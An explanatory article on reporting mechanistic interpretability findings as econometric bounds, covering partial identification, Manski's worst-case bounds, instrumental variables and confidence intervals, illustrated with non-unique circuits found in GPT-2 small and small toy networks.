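# Reporting interpretability findings as bounds when a model's internals are only partially identified

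## What it means for a claim about a network to be only partly settled by the evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers measure and alter the internals of a trained model to work out which parts produce a given behaviour or which pattern of internal numbers represents a given concept. The results often fit several incompatible answers, and more experiments of the same kind would not distinguish between them. In econometrics, the branch of economics that draws conclusions from data, analysts handle this problem with a method called partial identification. They report every answer that fits the evidence and their stated assumptions, either as a set or as a range with a lower and an upper bound.

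In a task called indirect object identification, a language model reads a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the park, and Bob threw a ball to" and should give "Alice" a higher probability than "Bob". Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They searched its roughly 32,500 internal connections for a small set that does the task alone, and found one with 1,158. With every other connection set to zero, the model still preferred the right name on 100% of test prompts. With those 1,158 switched off and all the others on, it scored 46.2%, which is about chance. These results are good by the field's usual standards, and a researcher could stop there and report the 1,158 connections as the mechanism for the task.

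Chen and colleagues ran the search again, this time with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The second set has 1,289 connections. It also scores 100% alone, and the model without it scores 45.8%. The two sets have 96 connections in common, 4.1% of their union. (The paper calls this close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so it is more like twice chance, but still very little.)

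Each set can do the task alone, but at most one of them can be the mechanism. The two sets are also not simply spare copies of each other, because the model fails when the first is switched off, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections are still running. Either the 96 connections they share matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes, and the scores quoted so far do not show which.

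### The vocabulary

A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In GPT-2 small, 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) produce them. The attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the MLPs transform the information at each position.

A feature is a direction or subspace of activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the colour blue or the refusal of a request. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature should correlate with its concept, and that strengthening or suppressing the feature should also change the model's behaviour as the concept suggests. They warn that a direction that meets both criteria may be only one of several internal representations of the same concept.

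A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Both sets of connections in GPT-2 are circuits in this sense, though Chen and colleagues call them "sheaves", their word for a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero.

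Disabling part of a network can mean different things. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or an average. Patching replaces it with its value on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. A patched activation still carries a lot of the original information, so a circuit can pass a test that uses patching and fail one that uses zero ablation.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it.

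A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining with a different random seed often recovers fewer than half of the same features.

### Identification is not sampling error

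Every claim is about some exact quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and the analyst should define it before choosing a method. The estimand is point-identified if only one value would fit unlimited data of the kind at hand. If several values would still fit, it is partially identified, and those values make up the identified set. Sampling error is a separate problem that arises because real data are limited. It produces a sampling interval, which shrinks as more data are collected, while the identified set stays the same size.

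*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability findings are statistical inferences and need the same safeguards, has a tiny example that makes the difference exact. An input $X$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes copy it, $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is $Y = A \lor B$, which is 1 if either node is. There are four candidate circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. To test a candidate, the analyst sets the nodes outside it to zero and checks how often the output goes wrong. Writing $L$ for that error rate,

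$$L(\{A\}) = L(\{B\}) = L(\{A,B\}) = 0, \qquad L(\varnothing) = p.$$

Suppose $p$ is one half and the analyst has to estimate it. The sampling error is about 10 percentage points with a hundred inputs and about 1 with ten thousand. But collecting more inputs never breaks the three-way tie at zero. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A,B\}$ and leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats $A$ and $B$ alike can choose between the remaining two circuits.

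A different kind of experiment, in which we set $A$ directly, does settle the question. If we force $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, the real network still outputs 1, through $B$, whereas circuit $\{A\}$ predicts 0. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real network outputs 1, but circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0. Only circuit $\{A,B\}$ predicts the correct output in both cases.

The toy network can also illustrate a numerical bound, though this example is not a published result. Suppose an analyst knows only that the network outputs $X$ and that circuit $\{A\}$ is perfectly faithful, and wants to know on what share of inputs the output would change if $A$ were set to zero and everything else were left running. When $X$ is 0, $A$ is already zero and nothing changes. When $X$ is 1, the rest of the network might supply the missing 1. The share therefore lies between 0 and $p$, the share of inputs on which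 $X$ is 1. It is 0 in the network above and $p$ in a network where $A$ is the only path. Both networks pass the faithfulness test, so the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without new evidence or a new assumption. If $p$ is one half, a perfect faithfulness score is compatible with anything from no effect to a change on half of all inputs.

The problem is worse in larger networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough that they could enumerate its circuits. They found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible when both use the same method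 of simplification but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of their explanations conflict by that standard. As they point out, these are toy networks on toy tasks, and the counts are little evidence of what to expect in a language model. The GPT-2 result is better evidence that the problem does not go away with scale.

### Four ways for a finding to go wrong

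*Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "active" brain regions out of a standard analysis. That error had a simple fix, a correction for running many tests at once. The paper separates four failure modes, and only one of them is of that sort:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analyst has skipped a standard correction. Example: test enough activation patterns in an untrained language model against the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some will correlate "significantly" by luck.
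- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. Example: in an 18-layer model that Barez and colleagues discuss, replacing all the MLPs with sparse, readable substitutes preserved the top prediction on only about half of prompts.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Example: the two circuits in GPT-2.
- Mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Example: a probe can read sentiment off a layer, and the researcher reports that the layer computes sentiment.

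The last of these is easy to fall into and fairly easy to check for. The paper describes probes for sentiment on each layer of BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did comfortably better than chance on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

Distinguishing estimation error from non-identifiability takes more care, because either can lead two teams studying the same model to report different circuits. If the disagreement fades as both teams add data, it was estimation error. If both circuits continue to score perfectly, more data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, and the teams need to run a new type of intervention or restrict which explanations count. Such a restriction is legitimate, but it is an assumption, and *Dead Salmons* recommends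 that researchers report it as one.

### Who needs a range

An auditor here is anyone who examines a model on behalf of people who will rely on the conclusion without repeating the work. This could be a developer's own safety team, an outside evaluator, or a body that checks whether a product complies with the law. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for technical documentation on the general logic of the system, and circuits are an obvious thing to include. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small on the same name-prediction task, using thousands of combinations of defensible settings. The most common conclusion was that the model's early layers were responsible, and the second most common was that its late layers were. An auditor who ran only one combination would report one of these conclusions, and readers of the report would not know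 about the other.

Auditors may also read features directly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe an auditor doing this for a request about growing a pathogen. With the original wording, the most active features concern "culture" in the laboratory sense, and the auditor blocks the request. After a small paraphrase, the most active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

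Reporting a range of values or a set of explanations helps because it separates what the auditor found from what the auditor assumed. If every explanation in the set supports the same decision, the ambiguity doesn't affect that decision. If they support different decisions, the people relying on the audit should know that before they act, and the auditor can see which missing experiment is worth running.

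An economist usually cannot rerun history, but researchers can intervene on any part of a network. Where they can run the missing experiment, they should do so and report one number instead of a bound. In the toy network, this takes two interventions. In GPT-2 small, the number of possible sets of connections has almost 9,800 digits, and when backup pathways switch on only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose them. An outside auditor may also lack the access needed to run those interventions.

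Méloux and colleagues discuss a more relaxed view, on which several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts behaviour and lets people control it. That seems right for someone who wants to steer a model and can check that the steering works. It suits an auditor much less well if they want to claim that disabling a certain circuit removes a dangerous behaviour, because a perfect faithfulness score still left a range from 0 to $p$ for that kind of claim.

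### Published bounds so far

As of December 2026, no published work appears to compute econometric bounds for a feature or a circuit, not even worst-case bounds, the simplest kind. Worst-case bounds let everything unobserved take its most extreme possible value. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) calls this the standard Manski no-assumptions bound, after the econometrician Charles Manski. For now, any such bound on a circuit, like the one for the toy network, is a constructed illustration.

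Several papers argue for taking identification seriously. *Dead Salmons* argues that researchers should report the whole class of equally good explanations, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes using identifiability theory to establish whether different methods converge on equivalent features. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow the practice of disclosing assumptions from econometrics, with the slogan "Validation is not identification". They searched the main text of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders worked from abstracts, which can hardly show what sections a paper has. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes an experimental approach, testing every subset of a given group of neurons in pre-trained models from three families to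 see whether disjoint subsets can each perform the task.

The nearest thing to a published bound comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Ladner and Althoff consider all the variants of a sentence that synonyms can produce and ask how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations. Searching for bad variants gives a lower limit on the worst case, and a proof gives an upper limit. They also bound how many of the 20 most active features survive. At one layer of GPT-2, even after retraining the autoencoder for robustness, they could guarantee only 2 or 3. These are real bounds, but the worst case is a single number that the weights and the set of variants already fix. The gap between the limits comes from the difficulty of the calculation, so a better algorithm would narrow it, whereas no algorithm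 can narrow an identified set.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that are provably faithful over a continuous range of inputs, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the dataset changes. Neither guarantee implies that the circuit is unique. In the two-pathway network, for example, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are each faithful on every possible input.

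The measure closest in form to a bound on a circuit is model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues introduced in 2019. As *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains, it bounds how important an input variable is across all the models that predict about equally well. A gene's importance, for example, is given as a range across these models instead of one model's score. That range concerns the inputs of many models, whereas a bound on a circuit would cover explanations of one model's internals.

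## How econometrics turns missing information into bounds

Worst-case bounds come from a short calculation, which is easiest to see with missing labels. Suppose an auditor has transcripts of 1,000 chatbot conversations and wants to know how often the chatbot misled the user. Reviewers have labelled 800 transcripts and marked 40 of those as misleading. Nobody has labelled the other 200, perhaps because the money ran out or because they were the hardest to judge.

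Write $y = 1$ for a misleading transcript and $d = 1$ for a labelled one. The estimand is $P(y=1)$, the share of misleading transcripts among all 1,000. It splits into a labelled part and an unlabelled part:

$$P(y=1) = P(y=1 \mid d=1)\,P(d=1) + P(y=1 \mid d=0)\,P(d=0).$$

The auditor knows three of the four numbers on the right. The rate among labelled transcripts is 40/800, or 0.05, and the labelled and unlabelled shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Call the missing number, the rate among the unlabelled transcripts, $u$. Then

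$$P(y=1) = 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.2u = 0.04 + 0.2u.$$

Since $u$ is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. If none of the 200 are misleading, the answer is 4%, and if all of them are, it is 24%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the transcripts have no label, regardless of what the reviewers found in the others.

Many analysts would drop the 200 unlabelled transcripts and report 5%. That is right if the unlabelled transcripts have the same rate as the labelled ones, an assumption known as "missing at random" or "exogenous selection". The 800 labels provide no evidence for or against this assumption, because it is about the other 200 transcripts.

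In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) applied this argument to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. If all 42 missing men were still homeless, 21 of the 106 had found homes, and if none of them were, 63 had. The share who had found homes is therefore between 20% and 59%. Researchers interviewed 31 women and found 14 of them again, of whom 3 had a home, so the women's share is between 10% and 65%. These bounds don't show which group did better, because the difference could be anywhere from about 45 points in the women's favour to 50 in the men's. Dropping the missing people would give 33% for men and 21% for women, which would suggest that men did better.

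The same calculation works for the average of any outcome with known limits. Filling every gap with the lowest possible value gives the lower bound, and filling every gap with the highest gives the upper bound. If the outcome has no upper limit, as with the money a user lost by following bad advice, a single missing loss could be arbitrarily large, so the average has no upper bound. The median can still have one. If 800 of 1,000 losses are known, the overall median must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the known losses, however extreme the missing ones are.

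### Treatment effects

An average treatment effect is the average outcome if everyone received a treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) treats estimating this effect as another missing-data problem, because we observe only one of the two outcomes for each person.

Suppose half of a group of job seekers take a training course. Six months later, 60% of those who took it have work, compared with 30% of those who didn't. Let $y(1)$ be a person's outcome with the course and $y(0)$ the outcome without it, where 1 means having work and 0 means not having it. We can't observe $a$, the share of untrained people who would have work if they had taken the course, or $b$, the share of trained people who would have work if they hadn't.

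$$E[y(1)] = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5a, \qquad E[y(0)] = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5b.$$

As $a$ and $b$ range from 0 to 1, the first average ranges from 0.30 to 0.80 and the second from 0.15 to 0.65. The lower bound on the effect is 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35, which occurs when the first average is at its lowest and the second at its highest. The upper bound is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, which occurs in the opposite case.

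This range has width 1, and so does every such range for a yes-or-no outcome. The range for $E[y(1)]$ is as wide as the untrained share, the range for $E[y(0)]$ is as wide as the trained share, and the two shares add up to 1. Before seeing any data, the analyst could say only that the effect was between −1 and 1, so the data cut the range in half. But the data can never determine the effect's sign, because each person's outcome might have been the same with or without the course, in which case the effect is zero.

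The raw difference of 0.3 is the effect only if the people who took the course were comparable to those who didn't. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) shows that a raw difference can make a helpful treatment look harmful. If a treatment helps everyone by the same amount but goes only to people with poor prospects, the treated can still end up worse off than the untreated.

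### Valid bounds and sharp bounds

A value belongs to the identified set if some way of filling in the missing data would produce it without contradicting the evidence or the stated assumptions. In the transcript example, 10% belongs because 60 of the 200 unlabelled transcripts could be misleading. No labelling of those 200 gives 3% or 25%. The 200 missing labels allow only 201 evenly spaced values, but treating them as a continuous range does no harm. The bounds of 4% and 24% are sharp, since moving either one inward would exclude a value consistent with the evidence.

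Bounds can also be valid but too wide. Molinari (2020) calls the result an outer region in the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, and one of the survey's examples can be restated in whole numbers. Suppose reviewers are grading 900 transcripts as mild, moderate or severe, and we want to know how many are moderate. They have graded 600, with 200 in each category, and 300 remain.

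An analyst who works from running totals can get bounds that are valid but wider than necessary. Between 200 and 500 transcripts are mild, and between 400 and 700 are mild or moderate. Subtracting one range from the other gives at most 700 − 200 = 500 moderate transcripts and at least 400 − 500 = −100, so the lower bound is zero because a count can't be negative. But the reviewers have already graded 200 transcripts as moderate, so the sharp bounds are 200 to 500.

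The subtraction makes the interval wider than necessary because, to get the lower end, the analyst counted the same 300 ungraded transcripts as severe in one total and mild in the other, and they can't be both. Subtraction did not cause this problem in the job-training example because $a$ and $b$ concern different people and can both be extreme at once.

An outer region is often easier to compute than the identified set, and is sometimes all an analyst needs. For example, an outer region of 0 to 500 is enough to establish that no more than 600 transcripts are moderate. Presenting 0 to 500 as the identified set would be a mistake, because readers would think the evidence is consistent with no transcripts being moderate.

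### When the answers are explanations instead of numbers

An identified set need not be a range. In the toy network where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all pass the faithfulness test. There is no useful sense in which $\{A\}$ is larger or smaller than $\{B\}$, and no circuit lies halfway between them. If half the defensible analyses of GPT-2 small attribute a task to its early layers and half to its late layers, averaging them would point to the middle layers, which none of the analyses support.

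To get an interval, the analyst must first pick a numerical property of the explanations, and the interval can vary greatly with that choice. The two circuits for the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, so the interval for circuit size is 1,158 to 1,289, which looks like close agreement. But the circuits share only 96 connections, so the interval for how many of the first circuit's connections the mechanism uses is 96 to 1,158.

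Both ranges cover only the explanations that somebody found, so neither is a worst-case bound. A further search could find a circuit outside them, so a range over known explanations tends to be too narrow, whereas an outer region is too wide. Some values between the known ones may also be impossible. For example, there may be no faithful circuit that uses 600 of the first circuit's connections.

### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

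Molinari describes the usual procedure. The analyst begins with the data alone, adds assumptions, and reports what each does to the bounds. For the training course, the results could look like this:

| What the analyst uses | Effect of the course on having work |
|---|---|
| No data | −1 to 1 |
| Data on who took the course and who found work | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| The same data, and the course never costs anyone a job | 0 to 0.65 |
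| The same data, and a lottery for places | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| A lottery, and the course never costs anyone a job | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| The same data, and people took the course at random | 0.30 |

The third row uses monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment can change the outcome in only one direction. If the course never keeps anyone from finding work, the 30% of untrained people who found work would also have found it with training. That raises the lower bound on $E[y(1)]$ to 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The 40% of trained people without work would also have been without it if untrained, which lowers the upper bound on $E[y(0)]$ to 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. The smallest possible effect is now zero, but the largest is unchanged. The conclusion that the course doesn't hurt on average comes entirely from the analyst's assumption, not from the data.

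A lottery is an example of an instrumental variable, something that affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose half the job seekers win a place by lottery. Of the winners, 90% take the course, and 10% of the losers get in some other way. Among both winners and losers, 60% of those who take the course find work, as do 30% of those who don't take it, so the overall figures are as before.

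The analyst can compute worst-case bounds for winners and losers separately. Among winners, $E[y(1)]$ is between 0.54 and 0.64, because only a tenth of the outcomes are missing. Among losers, it is between 0.06 and 0.96. Because the lottery is random, the true average is the same in both groups and must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.54 and 0.64. The same reasoning, applied mostly to the losers' data, puts $E[y(0)]$ between 0.27 and 0.37. Subtracting gives an effect of 0.17 to 0.37. Adding monotonicity raises the lower end to 0.24, the difference between the employment rates of winners (57%) and losers (33%).

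Intersecting the ranges also tests the assumption, which would be false if the winners' range and the losers' range didn't overlap. Some variables are only roughly suitable as instruments. For these, *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2009) studies a weaker assumption, under which the average outcome may rise with the variable instead of staying constant.

Balke and Pearl (1996), in *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data*, derived the tightest bounds on treatment effects in experiments with random assignment and imperfect compliance. In their causal graph, assignment affects treatment, treatment affects the outcome, and unmeasured traits may affect treatment and outcome but not assignment. With yes-or-no variables, there are four ways a person's treatment can depend on assignment and four ways the outcome can depend on treatment, so everyone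 belongs to one of 16 types. Each observed frequency is the sum of the shares of some of these types. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest effects consistent with the observed frequencies.

The graph can help because it ties together facts about the same people that the separate ranges for $E[y(1)]$ and $E[y(0)]$ leave apart. Here is an extreme case. Out of every 100 winners, 90 take the course and all find work, while the 10 who stay away don't. Out of every 100 losers, 10 take the course and 90 don't, and none of them find work. Intersecting the ranges gives an effect between 0.8 and 0.9, but the full structure gives exactly 0.9:

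- 90 winners succeeded with the course and 10 losers failed with it, so exactly 10% of people would fail with it.
- Among losers, the 10 who took the course are therefore all the people who would fail with it. The other 90 would have succeeded, and they found no work without it.
- Among winners, the people who would fail with the course must be the 10 who stayed away. They found no work without it either.

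So nobody finds work without the course, and 90% do with it.

The example requires some people who would take the course only if they lost the lottery. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, give four inequalities and show that Balke and Pearl's bounds are narrower than the simple intersection only when the data violate at least one of them. That can't happen if nobody does the opposite of their assignment. In the ordinary lottery above, both methods give 0.17 to 0.37. Swanson and colleagues also note that both sets of bounds are sharp, but under different assumptions. Calling a bound sharp without listing the assumptions is therefore not very informative.

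### The law of decreasing credibility

In 2003, Manski named the trade-off in the table the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. An analyst who assumes enough can always get a single number, but readers then have more reason to doubt it.

When one set of assumptions includes another, the law follows from elementary probability: "the lottery was fair and the course never hurts" can't be more likely than "the lottery was fair". When neither set includes the other, the law doesn't determine which is more credible. In the table, assuming a fair lottery gives much narrower bounds than assuming monotonicity, but it may well be the more credible assumption, because someone can check how the organisers drew the winners, while nobody can check that the course never cost anyone a job.

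Manski's 1992 paper discusses a popular model with normally distributed errors that many economists mistook for a generalisation of exogenous selection. The model drops the assumption that the unobserved influences on selection and on the outcome are independent, but it adds assumptions about the shape of the relationships and the distribution of the errors. Switching to it is therefore not a more cautious choice.

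Assumptions can also hold approximately. An analyst who doubts that the unlabelled transcripts resemble the labelled ones can use a sensitivity parameter to relax that assumption gradually instead of assuming the worst case.

### Adding sampling error

So far we have treated the 1,000 transcripts as the whole population. If they are instead a random sample from millions of conversations, 4% and 24% are estimates, with standard errors of about 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points. The auditor then has to widen the range to account for sampling error, and the amount depends on what the wider range is supposed to contain.

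One option is an interval that contains the entire identified set in 95% of samples. Extending each end by the usual 1.96 standard errors gives 2.8% to 26.6%. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed an interval that contains the true value, wherever it lies in the set, in at least 95% of large samples. The true rate can't be near both 4% and 24%, so in practice the interval can miss it on only one side, and the whole 5% risk of error can go to that side. Nobody knows which side that is, so both ends use a multiplier of 1.645, which gives 3.0% to 26.2%.

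This argument fails when the identified set is very narrow, because the true value can then be close to both ends. Using 1.645 regardless would let coverage fall towards 90%. It would also have the absurd result that an auditor with one missing label reports a narrower interval than an auditor with none. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier $C$ to solve

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\text{estimated width of the set}}{\text{larger standard error}}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

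where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When the set is wide, the first term is practically 1 and $C$ is 1.645. When the set is a single point, $C$ is 1.96. If reviewers had labelled all but two of the 1,000 transcripts and marked 40 as misleading, $C$ would be about 1.83. With ten labels missing it would already be down to 1.65.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general version of this result depends on a previously unnoticed condition. The estimate of the set's width has to become unusually precise as the width approaches zero. Missing labels meet this condition because the width is the unlabelled share, and a share close to zero is easy to estimate precisely. The condition can fail in other problems, and Stoye gives alternative intervals for those cases.

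Imbens and Manski leave the choice of interval to the application. The shorter interval is enough for a claim about the chatbot's actual rate of misleading answers. The longer one is safer if the audit is supposed to show every rate consistent with the evidence, for instance because someone else will apply a decision rule to the whole range. It also contains the true rate at least as often as the shorter one.

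In this example the choice hardly matters, because missing labels account for most of the width. Even with 100,000 transcripts in the same proportions, the shorter interval would be 3.9% to 24.2%. Labelling 100 of the original 200 unlabelled transcripts would narrow the interval far more. If five of those 100 were misleading, the bounds would be 4.5% to 14.5% before sampling error.

When an analyst intersects several estimated ranges, the resulting range tends to be too narrow in small samples. It runs from the highest estimated lower bound to the lowest estimated upper bound, and chance has often made the first too high and the second too low. Manski and Pepper examine this bias.

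### From Manski to the present

Before 1989, economists and statisticians derived bounds only occasionally. Molinari's survey goes back to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded regression coefficients when the variables contain measurement error. The systematic approach began with Manski's 1989 journal article, *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. His paper on treatment effects followed a year later. James Robins, a co-author of the review by Swanson and colleagues, also published bounds on treatment effects in 1989.

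Manski's 1992 paper gives three reasons why researchers took so long to derive these bounds, even though the arithmetic is simple. First, when they took up the selection problem in the 1970s, they used models that fixed the form of every relationship in advance, so they didn't ask what they could learn from the data without such a model. Second, they regarded a quantity as either identified or not, and assumed that bounds would be uninformative. Third, they mostly studied averages of outcomes with no natural limits, such as the logarithm of wages, and when some of those outcomes are missing, the average can't be bounded without further assumptions.

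By the time Elie Tamer reviewed the field in 2010, it had grown well beyond missing data. A large part of Molinari's 2020 survey concerns incomplete models. For example, a model of competing firms may predict that one of two firms will enter a market, but not which one. The parameters of such a model can be only partially identified even when the data are perfect.

Applied researchers have been slower to adopt the method. Maringgele (2025) attributes this to a shortage of usable software and of direct comparisons between methods. This bachelor's thesis, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, compares bounding algorithms in thousands of simulations and provides a Python package that implements several of them.

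## Which claims about a network can be pinned to one value

The bounds on the training course's effect were wide because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course. With a neural network, researchers can observe both cases by running the model on a sentence, running it again on the same sentence with one attention head switched off, and comparing the outputs.

Researchers can pin some claims about a network to one value because anyone with a copy of a model knows its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A forward pass, one run from input to output, is also deterministic, so the same weights and input give the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Chatbots usually pick each word at random from a list of probabilities, but the forward pass that produces the list involves no chance. Researchers can also overwrite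 any activation on any input, even with values that would never occur in normal use.

In the toy network with two pathways, a perfect faithfulness score for circuit $\{A\}$ narrowed the effect of switching $A$ off only to between 0 and $p$. Running the network with $A$ set to zero gives the exact effect, which is 0.

Averages work the same way. Suppose the analyst states a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y(x,i)$ between 0 and 1 for running the network on input $x$ under intervention $i$. The estimand is

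$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

The analyst can compute $Y$ for any input and any intervention, so $\theta$ is point-identified. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of 500 prompts and there is only one intervention, running each prompt with and without it takes 1,000 forward passes and gives the exact average effect. If there are too many prompts to run, the analyst can run a sample, and the only uncertainty is sampling error. An auditor who can't run the interventions may only be able to give a range for $\theta$.

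The estimand has to specify the intervention, because setting a component to zero and setting it to its average can have different effects. Suppose a network's output is $Y = X \land C$, where $C$ is a node that always equals 1. Setting $C$ to zero changes the output whenever $X$ is 1, so the effect is $p$, the probability that $X$ is 1. Setting $C$ to its average changes nothing, because the average is 1. Both values are exact, but "the effect of ablating $C$" could refer to either one.

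### From a large effect to the mechanism

The toy networks show that the size of an effect does not reliably indicate where a mechanism is, though researchers often treat a large effect as a sign that they have found it. Setting $C$ to zero has a large effect, but $C$ is a constant and carries no information about the input. In the two-pathway network, $A$ carries that information, but setting it to zero has no effect because $B$ still supplies the 1.

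Any claim fully defined in terms of a network's weights, inputs and interventions has one true value, even if finding it would take too much computation. The claim "these 1,158 connections are the mechanism" is not fully defined without a criterion for what makes a circuit the mechanism. Even with a criterion, if two circuits meet it, knowing the weights doesn't help to choose between them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe how this plays out with patching. A researcher overwrites the activations $\mathbf{h}_S$ of a set of components $S$ with other values $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_S$, finds that the model's average behaviour changes, and reports that $S$ is the mechanism. What the experiment establishes is

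$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[p(\mathbf{y}\mid do(\mathbf{h}_S:=\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_S),\mathbf{x})\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\big],$$

where $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that the experimenter has set. The report also implies that the model needs $S$ and that no other set of components would serve. To test need as well as sufficiency, they endorse an existing recommendation to patch in both directions: restore $S$ in a run that has gone wrong, and corrupt $S$ in a run that has gone right.

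That is good advice, but a circuit can pass both tests without being unique. Chen and colleagues describe two circuits in GPT-2 small that are each sufficient alone, and the model fails if either is removed.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims with evidence. Its three rungs are association, which covers what goes together in observed data; intervention, which covers what happens when someone changes something; and counterfactuals, which cover what would have happened in one particular case. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal.

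| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
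| Counterfactual | On a prompt that did jailbreak the model, which change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | On this forward pass, this change would have caused a refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't support a claim on the next. A layer's activations might predict refusal only because an earlier layer has picked up something else about the prompt that affects both. Replacing the activations would show whether they affect refusal, which more prediction data can't do.

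Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their rung allows. They had a language model extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and place both the method and the wording of each claim on the ladder. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had wording from a higher rung than their method. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because the paper described an intervention with a verb like "encodes" or a phrase like "the circuit".

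This figure depends heavily on how claims are coded. The codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover the information. Excluding claims whose gap depended only on such conventions lowered the figure to 47.0%. Seven language models repeated the classification and agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The codebook also treats "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim because it implies uniqueness, but the same paper correctly explains elsewhere that uniqueness is a separate question from which rung a claim is on. A researcher could answer every counterfactual question about a circuit and still not know whether another circuit performs the task equally well.

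### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This is usually true of claims about people. Suppose Maria took a training course and found work, and we want to know whether she would have found it without the course. Pearl's method is to infer Maria's unobserved traits from what happened (abduction), remove the course (action), and work out the result with those traits held fixed (prediction). We can seldom infer enough about the traits from the data to get one answer.

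The paper applies the recipe to a model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have output if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Abduction here would mean finding out what determined the answer "Paris" besides the recorded activations.

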